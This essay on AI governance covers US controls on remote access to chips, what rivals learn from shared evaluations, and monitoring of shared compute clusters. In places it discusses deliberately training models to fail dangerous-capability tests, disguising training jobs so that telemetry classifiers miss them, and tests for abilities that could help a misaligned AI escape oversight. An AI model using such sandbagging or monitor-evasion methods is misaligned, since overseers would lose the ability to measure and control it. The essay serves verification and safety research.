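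It is also unclear whether BIS would count each Chinese user separately. Katten advises data centres to track the computing they give to each customer group, while WilmerHale describes the limit as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a site. If five Chinese companies each used 200 H100s, they would exceed the limit together but not individually.

Safety research is not exempt from the licence requirement. The only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products to online shoppers, and the supplier must report the arrangement. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Europe to recommend products without a licence, but a Chinese AI company that wanted them for safety tests would need its supplier or host to obtain one.

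Where these doubts arise, BIS can also require a licence by notifying a supplier that specified items for a specified customer need one. But it reviews applications under the new limit case by case, with no presumption of refusal. If the United States had agreed to a joint cluster with China, it could presumably license the project. The rule is a bigger obstacle to a cluster that European states might want to build with Chinese partners without US involvement.

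### Arguments over the limit

The case for the rule is that a company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns, so a ban on sales alone is easy to evade. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to control remote access. One company behind the concern is Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based firm that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. According to Global News, Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

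BIS had supported that same bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that its older control on exports "for an entity" in China has covered some of these rentals since 2023, and it advises companies that violated that control to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier guidance may find this hard to accept.

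Others object that the limit is too low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. WilmerHale calls the new figure notably low. That criticism is fair if the purpose is to prevent China from training the largest models, since the 758 H100s it allows would contribute very little. The limit makes more sense if officials are worried about China using the chips to run models and experiments.

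American policy isn't entirely consistent on this point. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made it possible to license sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. The conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to American users, and checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. So a Chinese company might get a licence to own chips at home, though it could not rent the same chips abroad in any quantity without a licence.

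China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese experts told the state-run newspaper that the restrictions would not stop China's progress in AI. They may be right, but they would probably say this even if it were untrue.

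BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, pushed it through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. His Chinese counterparts could reasonably wonder how long they would keep their share of a joint cluster of American chips. If they expected to lose it in the next dispute, they would be unwise to move much of their safety work there, and so would free fewer of their own chips for other work.

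## What could a rival learn from shared evaluation tools and tests?

Governments can share tests without sharing chips, and Bessent's remarks on exchanging testing practices suggest that the United States and China are closer to doing this than to building a joint cluster. But a rival that sees how a test works could use the same methods to get better performance out of its own models. In some fields, it could also learn state secrets from the test questions.

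How much a rival learns depends on which parts of a test it sees. Suppose a government wants to test whether a model can break into computer networks. It needs software to run the test and a set of tasks, such as 100 practice networks to attack. It also needs a method of elicitation, or techniques for drawing the best possible performance from the model. Running the test then produces results. The government can share any of these four parts without the others.

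### Software and tasks

A rival would learn the least from the evaluation software. A framework such as Inspect runs a geography quiz the same way it runs a test of cyber-attack skills. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating on such frameworks would probably avoid the risks of sharing evaluation methods. Trying to keep Inspect from China would be pointless anyway, because UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) published the code in April 2024.

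The evaluation framework Inspect has features for prompt engineering (finding instructions that get better answers) and for giving a model tools. A skilled tester chooses settings for these features that work well on a particular kind of task. A government that shared its whole setup would therefore also share its elicitation method, perhaps without meaning to. It could avoid this by sharing the framework without the settings.

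Bucknall and colleagues point out that a test of whether a model produces false or biased content needs no secrets. A test of whether it can carry out cyber-attacks may need some. Even tasks without secrets can help a rival, because developers train models on tasks that a computer can score. The model makes many attempts, and the training reinforces whatever led to success. A hundred computer networks built for practising attacks, with automatic scoring, could therefore help a rival train a model to attack more effectively.

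A leaked task also spoils the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 31 models, which found strong evidence that about half had test questions in their training data. Most such leaks are probably accidental, but a rival that had the tasks in advance could deliberately train its model to pass a safety test, or to fail a test of a dangerous skill so that the model looked harmless.

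### Elicitation can improve a model

One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes elicitation as "applying capability enhancing techniques". Its examples include better prompts, extra tools, further training on the relevant skill and several copies of a model working together. Developers also use all of these techniques to improve their products.

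Step-by-step prompting is the best-known case. In the 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. An OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder one. The model was the same, but it now wrote out intermediate steps and built on them instead of answering at once. A tester who didn't know the trick would have badly underestimated the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have the same instruction in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

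Testers can't avoid this overlap by testing less thoroughly. An attacker would try to get the most out of a model, so a weak test gives false reassurance. Under the developer's framework, testers should allow for the resources of the people who might misuse the model. So a thorough method for eliciting a dangerous skill is close to a guide to misusing the model effectively.

The gains can be large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without a given technique. For most of the techniques examined, it would have taken more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty. If a leader has 10 units of computing power and a laggard has 2, a technique worth a fivefold increase would cancel the leader's advantage on the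 task it improves, provided the leader didn't use it too. But these gains apply to particular tasks, and one can't simply multiply them together. Developers have also built some of these techniques into newer models, so there may be less left to gain from them.

In agentic tasks, a model takes many actions in a row. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that changing the elicitation method made much more difference on some of these tasks than changing the model version.

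*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied how extra computing power during a test affects models' performance. The researchers used one standard agent program (software that lets a model act step by step) and kept the rest of the method simple. Models could write more, condense their earlier work to make room and resubmit their answers. The extra computing power helped only a little on HealthBench, a medical test. One possible reason is that more reasoning can't supply a medical fact the model never learned, but the study also suggests that the scoring or the agent program might be the cause. The study treats its results as a conservative lower bound, because more elaborate methods might change the scores.

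If missing knowledge is the right explanation, a rival would gain more from elicitation methods for hacking, where a model can try again after a failure, than from methods for skills that depend on rare facts. The sensitive methods are the unpublished ones, since a rival would gain nothing from a method it already knew, and Chinese developers already know about step-by-step prompting. The United States couldn't take back a method after explaining it, though it could cut off a partner's access to a shared cluster.

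### How a score can guide a rival

Someone trying to build a dangerous capability into a model needs to know which changes are working. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a quantitative test of the capability could show them.

Suppose a rival has two ways of training a model to attack networks, and the resulting models have true success rates of 30% and 33%. With a test of 100 tasks, the worse model would score higher about a third of the time by luck. With 2,500 tasks, this would happen only about 1% of the time. The larger test lets the rival choose the better training method and then repeat the process. Unfortunately, a safety institute also wants a large test, because it needs to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

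A rival needs the tasks and the scoring rules to use a test in this way. Results for someone else's model are less useful to it, but they can still show that a skill is achievable. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that leaked results could point competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising. Partners could limit this by reporting only whether a model is above or below an agreed level of danger, though that would make the result harder for other scientists to check.

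A government can also reveal information to a rival by describing its testing. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of a developer that starts red teaming (deliberately trying to bring out harmful behaviour) for a dangerous capability. Others might conclude that its models could plausibly have that capability. If the developer explains in detail how it checks for misuse, it might also expose facts about a model's design or training data.

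A model's owner may also learn about the tester. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an AI agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

### Secret knowledge in weapons tests

Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers can also reveal weapons knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, the tester has to know whether the answer is right. For nuclear weapons, governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A question about one technical step may reveal that the step matters, and an answer key confirms which answer is correct. UK AISI notes that state testers have an advantage because they can use national security information that private companies don't have. A test that draws on this information is riskier to share.

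The American AI company Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, found a partial way around this. They built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

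NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and kept other information classified. To protect its users' conversations, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test cases, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

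By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in the preliminary test and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test cases were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If this test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 cases is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

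In real use, the classifier raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic cleared these with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know the company had switched it on.

The two partners showed that a government can supply a useful product built from secret knowledge without revealing that knowledge. But they had the advantage of working in the same country, under the same secrecy laws. China has its own nuclear weapons, so it might learn little about building them from such a list, although it could learn what American experts consider most revealing. The greater danger may be that a copy leaks to a country or group without nuclear weapons.

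Sharing only the finished classifier wouldn't remove this risk. Someone with unlimited access could reword a question many times and see which versions it flagged. In separate work on its safeguards, Anthropic gave American and British government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. This was useful to Anthropic because the testers then reported their findings to the company, which a rival might not do.

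### Can anyone run a test without revealing it?

An outside tester normally sends questions to the developer's system, where the developer could read them. The developer could instead give the tester the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but developers rarely agree to this. Weights are expensive to produce, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that people increasingly see protecting the weights as a matter of national security.

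A third option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. This is a form of attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or software about what it is or what it has run. Both sides check the fingerprint before the developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

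Either side can also hide parts of its code, which might include an elicitation method. The enclave then has to confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how staff from Anthropic and the UK institute tried an early version in 2024. In place of their secrets, the staff used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and the computation took only 71 seconds of that.

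In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a later pilot that used real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit group that evaluates AI, used unpublished questions on subjects including weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private questions designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit group whose software coordinated the tests.

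Trask and colleagues give no scores for the model, so their report is evidence only about the procedure. They also acknowledge gaps in that procedure. The model depended on some private Google code that nobody outside could fully inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the system software to check that it matched the published version. Google owned the model and ran the computers, and its own services signed and verified the attestation that vouched for the software.

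The method protects the tester only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against it. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google and the chips came from Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. AVERI could accept relying on them, but a Chinese institute testing an American model probably couldn't. If the partners used Chinese chips and a Chinese cloud instead, the Americans would have the same objection.

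Scale is another difficulty, because the pilot ran on a single H100 and the largest models need many chips. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Even a perfect enclave would hide only what goes into the test. AVERI's staff read and judged the model's answers, so a rival in their place would still learn what the model could do.

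### What allied institutes share

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research insights. The wider network of institutes has promised to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves each institute to decide for itself what to share. Thurnherr suggests asking whether sharing the information would reveal a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security.

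| Information | Thurnherr's proposal for the network |
|---|---|
| Testing software, evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| Detailed test methods, including elicitation | Decide case by case |
| Results of pre-release tests, after the model's release | Decide case by case |
| Results of pre-release tests, before the model's release | Withhold |
| Access to unreleased models, and model weights | Withhold |

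An institute might still share some of the withheld items with one trusted ally. The ordering is much like that of Bucknall and colleagues, but the similarity is weak confirmation because Thurnherr is an author of both. The ordering is also a proposal, not a record of what institutes do. The caution is partly commercial, because a company may stop cooperating if an institute passes on its secrets, and the institute may have no legal power to compel cooperation.

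Even a close ally can lose access. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly didn't let the UK institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* included no explanation from the company. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had been able to test the earlier Mythos 5, even though that model was restricted to selected American organisations. An American promise to let Chinese officials test unreleased models would presumably also depend on the companies' consent, unless Washington had the power to compel them.

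### What rivals could discuss

Guest and Williams looked for subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss in unofficial talks without helping each other build dangerous systems or revealing how capable their own systems were. One subject they suggest is how to govern testing, including lessons from using outside auditors and red teams. These talks could avoid unpublished technical details.

They also see room for technical discussion of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) escape human oversight. A plausible reason is that neither government wants a model that escapes its supervisors. Discussing these tests still carries some risk, because a model that is good at avoiding detection could also be useful in a cyber-attack.

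Even the choice of subjects can be revealing. If the Americans talked mainly about AI-enabled cyber-attacks, the Chinese might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models had become better at them. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on a fixed list of subjects well in advance and covering all of them at every meeting, whatever their latest models could do.

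## Can partners detect a rival's strategic progress on a shared system?

A government that hands over a test method can't see what the other side does with it at home. A jointly run computer looks safer because the partners are present while the work happens and might notice if a rival used the machine to build up its strategic AI capability.

### The claim and what it needs

Bucknall and colleagues argue that it is "less costly for a given party to detect a rival's progress" on shared infrastructure towards a decisive capability, because all the partners can use that infrastructure. They conclude that it is less likely to give a rival a significant undetected advantage over its partners. They make the argument in one sentence and offer no model, data or historical case in support.

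The claim is only that an undetected gain is less likely, and it doesn't specify how much less. It also doesn't rule out a rival making a large gain in full view of everyone.

The reasoning has a gap, because a partner can use a system without seeing what others do with it. American and Chinese testers can both download Inspect without learning anything about each other's tests. Customers of a cloud company may even use the same machines, but only the company can see what all of them are doing. So the claim can hold only if the partners run the system together or its operator shares the records with all of them.

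Even then, four things have to be true before a government can rely on it:

- The rival does its strategic work on the shared system.
- The partners can see enough of that work to recognise it.
- They recognise it in time.
- They can do something about it.

Bucknall and colleagues' sentence covers only detection, but timing and response matter just as much to a government, because detecting a rival's gain doesn't reverse it. If each of the four conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time.

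### Would a rival do strategic work where others can watch?

Partners can see the jobs that run on a shared cluster, but not the national chips that sharing frees for other work or what a rival's engineers do at home with the skills they picked up.

A rival that knows its partners are watching will also prefer to do sensitive work elsewhere. Monitoring then acts mainly as a deterrent. It keeps the shared chips for safety research, but the partners will rarely detect anything, and they would learn very little about the rival's overall progress from a clean record on the shared cluster.

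Monitoring deters a state more when the state has other chips to use. A country with plenty of its own loses almost nothing by keeping strategic work off the shared system. A country short of advanced chips, as China is under American export controls, has more reason to risk using the shared ones. The partners are therefore most likely to catch strategic work when the rival badly needs the shared system, which is also when the system adds most to the rival's capability.

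### What can the operator see?

Cloud companies already collect a good deal of information about their customers to send bills and manage their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they use this information to help governments enforce AI rules. The operator of a shared cluster would have the same kinds of information, and could require users to disclose more as a condition of access.

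| What the operator observes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Which institution submitted a job | Whom the institution is really working for |
| Size and length of jobs | The most computing a team could have done | What the team used it for |
| Power use | Whether the chips are probably training a model | What the model is for |
| Network traffic | Whether the chips are working together or serving outside users | What the messages contain |
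| Code, data and models | What the program does and what the model can do | What the team will do with the results at home |

Records of job size are most useful for ruling out the development of certain systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that data-centre operators know how much computing each customer uses, so they can tell when it is too little to develop those systems. The paper also explains that network traffic can help show whether a cluster is training a model or serving one to the public, because serving needs a constant internet connection, whereas a training cluster usually reads its data from local storage.

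The partners could use these records for a kind of audit that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. The parties then work out whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

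Accounting for the chip-hours used on a shared cluster is much better at detecting large training runs than small jobs. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the partners confirm how 700,000 of those were used. The remaining 20,000 are less than 1% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported using to train V3, so nobody could have secretly trained a comparable model in that month. But adapting an existing model of 100 billion parameters to a billion tokens of specialist text takes only about 420 chip-hours on H100s, so the unconfirmed time would be enough to do that more than 40 times.

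Operators of shared machines often use virtualisation, software that divides one physical machine among several users. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this hides the chips' low-level readings and makes it hard to tell which user was responsible for which activity. The operator of a joint cluster could avoid some of this problem by giving each team whole chips for the length of its job, though this would probably waste some capacity.

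### How well can instruments recognise training?

Several researchers have tried to identify what a chip is doing without reading any code or data, using physical differences between training a model and running one. Running a model takes only a forward pass, in which data moves through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the model's parameters and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as just processing it.

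In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these once a second and trained a classifier to tell training from everything else.

These readings come from the chip itself, so whoever controls the machine might falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second. Training was especially recognisable when the chip updated the model's parameters, because it then drew power in a distinctive way.

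Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on a data centre's power supply could detect training, which would take much less equipment than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. The building's total power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts as some chips slow down, so the researchers tracked it with a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to follow a drifting tone. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

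All three teams also tested jobs that they had deliberately disguised.

| Study | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy on ordinary jobs | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings for a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% within a day |

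These are good results for methods that reveal nothing directly about a model's contents. Disguise also reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The disguise that worked best against the data-centre meter needed 93% more computing to train a small model equally well, so a team with a fixed allotment on a shared cluster could do only about half as much training.

But the evidence behind these percentages is limited. One study used a single chip, and another used no real data centre. The data-centre meter detects a rhythm that some other work also produces, such as processing a large batch of text with a finished model. Real opponents could also disguise their work in ways that nobody has tested.

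Rahman and Tajdari improved their classifier over five rounds, each time inventing new disguises and then training the classifier to recognise them. In the last round the disguiser knew how the classifier worked, and some disguises fooled the existing version up to 94% of the time. The researchers call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. On a jointly built cluster it would be normal, because the rival's engineers would have helped to write the classifier. The partners could retrain it to recognise each new disguise, but only after discovering that disguise.

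Detection also depends on who runs the shared cluster. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips from an operator who controls them. A customer can disguise a job but can't change the readings, while an operator might do both unless special hardware prevents it. A rival is in the customer's position if neutral staff run the cluster, and closer to the operator's if its own engineers do. Joint operation makes a system easier to trust because each side knows how it works, but harder to trust because each side might be able to change the readings.

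### Why is strategic work harder to recognise than training?

All three detectors are designed to identify whether a chip is training a model. On a cluster built for AI safety research, chips will often be training models without anyone breaking a rule. The partners want to know whether a job is helping a rival's army or intelligence services, and none of these studies tested whether a detector could show that.

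An earlier survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), lists as an open question whether a computing provider's records could show that someone is using a model for malicious cyber activity. The newer studies have made progress on recognising training, but not on detecting this kind of misuse.

Access to the code would help more. It would expose a team that had simply lied about its job, for instance by describing a military image-recognition project as a test of chatbot safety. If a team ran 10 falsely described jobs and its partners inspected a random 5% of all jobs, the partners would have a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 10. Inspecting 20% would raise the chance to 89%.

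Partners learn much less from a job's code when the job could serve two purposes. A program that trains a model to find software flaws looks the same whether the team wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The team may not have decided yet, or its government may decide later.

Distinguishing safety research from strategic research on a shared system is harder than distinguishing nuclear tests from earthquakes. Explosions and earthquakes are different physical events, so scientists could hope to tell them apart with better instruments. But if safety research and strategic research involve the same calculation, a better power meter won't help.

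The partners would do better to ask what a model can do than what it is for, because testers can at least try to measure its abilities. They could agree that nobody may train a model on the cluster above a certain level of skill at cyber-attacks, and test each model before it leaves. But this limit would block some useful safety research that needs dangerous models, and the partners would have to show each other what they had made.

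### A few strategic jobs among thousands

Suppose the partners somehow had a good detector of strategic work. Their shared cluster runs 10,000 jobs, 10 of them strategic. The detector catches 95% of the strategic jobs and falsely flags 1% of the others.

On average, the detector flags 9.5 of the 10 strategic jobs, but it also flags 99.9 of the 9,990 innocent ones. Only about 9% of these roughly 109 flags are real. A partner who accused a rival on the basis of one flag would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, even though the detector seems excellent. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than real finds because the target is rare.

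| Detector | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 98.9% detection, 3.06% false alarms | 9.9 | 305.7 | 3% |
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms, then a human review | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% |

The third row uses the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for recognising training, as if the same classifier could recognise strategic work equally well. At those rates, the classifier finds nearly every strategic job but also raises 300 false alarms. The last row assumes that reviewers confirm 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones.

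A busy cluster would run far more than 10,000 jobs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory dataset of 880,000 jobs over six months in 2023, or nearly 4,800 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would have to examine about 48 legitimate jobs every day.

The partners can reduce the problem by looking at teams instead of single jobs. Say the 10,000 jobs come from 100 teams with 100 jobs each, and one team runs all 10 strategic jobs. That team would have about 10 flags. An innocent team would average one and would almost never reach 10 by chance.

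This only works if false alarms fall on teams at random, and they probably wouldn't. A team doing honest research on AI and cyber-attacks would set off the detector repeatedly because its work resembles strategic work. The partners would then have to judge which of a small number of suspicious teams were honest, which is still much better than facing 109 unrelated flags.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

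Better statistics wouldn't settle how many false alarms and missed cases the partners should accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, takes the failed negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban as a warning. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed on-site inspections. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviets offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven. Neither number came from a seismologist; each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could live with and how much spying the inspectors might do.

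Based on the same two numbers, partners on a shared cluster who could open only three of the 109 flagged jobs, chosen at random, would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a strategic one. With seven, the chance would be just under half. A government that wanted the project to fail could call either chance hopeless, while one that wanted it to succeed could point out that few states would risk being caught at those odds for the sake of a single job.

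In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. Partners in a shared cluster could similarly allow only the kinds of job that they can check easily and run the rest on their own systems, though this would make the cluster less useful.

### Would the partners find out in time?

Large training runs last for weeks or months, which leaves plenty of time for detection. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the meter usually detected undisguised training from a single five-minute reading. With the most effective disguise, it detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all the remaining runs would have gone undetected even with longer monitoring.

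Small jobs are harder to catch in time. A team that needs only half an hour to adapt a large model might have copied the result before anyone looked at the first warning. People also review flags much more slowly than instruments raise them. Reviewers who could examine five flags a day would need about three weeks to get through 109, and their governments would then want to discuss the findings before accusing anyone.

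Daley argues that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants chips that report on runs in progress and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious work.

A shared cluster has an advantage because its operator can control what leaves it. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep model weights inside a data centre, so that inspectors can monitor how people use the model there. The partners could adapt this by holding every trained model on the cluster until reviewers had cleared it. Even a three-week review would then finish before the model left. Honest researchers would dislike the delay, and the rule wouldn't stop anyone from taking useful ideas home.

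### What could they do about it?

On paper, the operator of a shared machine has strong powers. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, when a customer breaks the rules, a cloud company could switch off a job, reduce the customer's computing capacity, impose a fine or refuse all further access. No government has such direct power over its rival's own data centres.

The partners' ability to use these powers depends on how they had set up the project. If the cluster were in the rival's territory, the rival could keep it running. If every decision needed the consent of all members, the accused state could veto its own punishment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. That is sensible protection against a false accusation, but the partners would have to exclude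 the accused state from the vote and still decide quickly.

The threat of losing access deters a rival only if its expected loss is greater than its expected gain. Suppose a strategic job is worth 10 to the rival and future access to the cluster is worth 30. The rival keeps the gain from the job even if its partners catch it. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of losing access is above one in three. If future access is worth only 12, the chance has to be above 83%. Partners therefore have little power over each other when they share a small cluster that none of them needs. The threat also weakens when the project is about to end.

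Nobody can take back a model that a rival has copied or a training method that its engineers have learned. The partners can only prevent further gains and penalize the rival for the last one. Daley therefore wants governments to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on responses such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. Otherwise they would have to negotiate the penalty with the state that had just broken the rules.

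### Watching a rival's own machines

The most important strategic work will probably happen on national machines, so a government may want its partners to accept monitoring there too. Inspectors could learn much more about a rival's progress this way, but national machines are harder to monitor than a shared cluster.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check that a state uses AI chips as declared, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that the state has no hidden data centres. On a shared cluster, the operator's list of jobs provides much of this information for that site, but none about hidden sites elsewhere.

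On a national machine, the rival keeps the records, so inspectors may have to rely on outside instruments. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power meter could rule out. Ruling it out is difficult because the energy a calculation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, and a meter shows only the total.

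Suppose a state declares a job of 100 units, and inspectors know only that each unit takes between 1 and 1.5 joules. They have to accept any reading up to 150 joules. If the job really took 100 joules, the state could have used the other 50 for hidden work. At half a joule per unit, that would be enough for 100 units, as many as it declared. If the inspectors could narrow the range to between 1 and 1.05 joules, the hidden work could not exceed 10 units.

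For Nvidia's A100 chip, the researchers found that in the worst case a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) This is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a real schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when they assumed that inspectors had much more access, including the right to rerun the declared work under known conditions. A meter is therefore weak evidence about a national data centre on its own, but quite strong evidence when combined with cooperation.

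Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their study also covers only very large projects, which use thousands of chips for months, so it offers less help with the small jobs that would be hard to detect on a shared cluster.

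Rivals have developed monitoring methods together before agreeing on a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles because the technology changes too fast. He also notes that the scientists worked within existing arms-control institutions.

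He suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, in which engineers test what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly, and what else it reveals. A shared cluster would suit these tests well, even if no rival ever ran a strategic job on it, because the partners would know exactly which jobs had run. They could then measure how often their instruments were wrong before relying on them in each other's data centres.

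## Does knowing about a rival's progress make either side safer?

Detecting a rival's progress helps a government only if it responds well. A state that learns its rival is close behind may drop safety precautions to stay ahead, and one that learns its rival is about to win may attack. A state that sees its rival is far behind may feel able to slow down. Even perfect monitoring could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Most of the research on which outcome to expect consists of mathematical models.

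### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. (A journal published the model in 2016.) Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

score = capability − safety

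The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. The winning team's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

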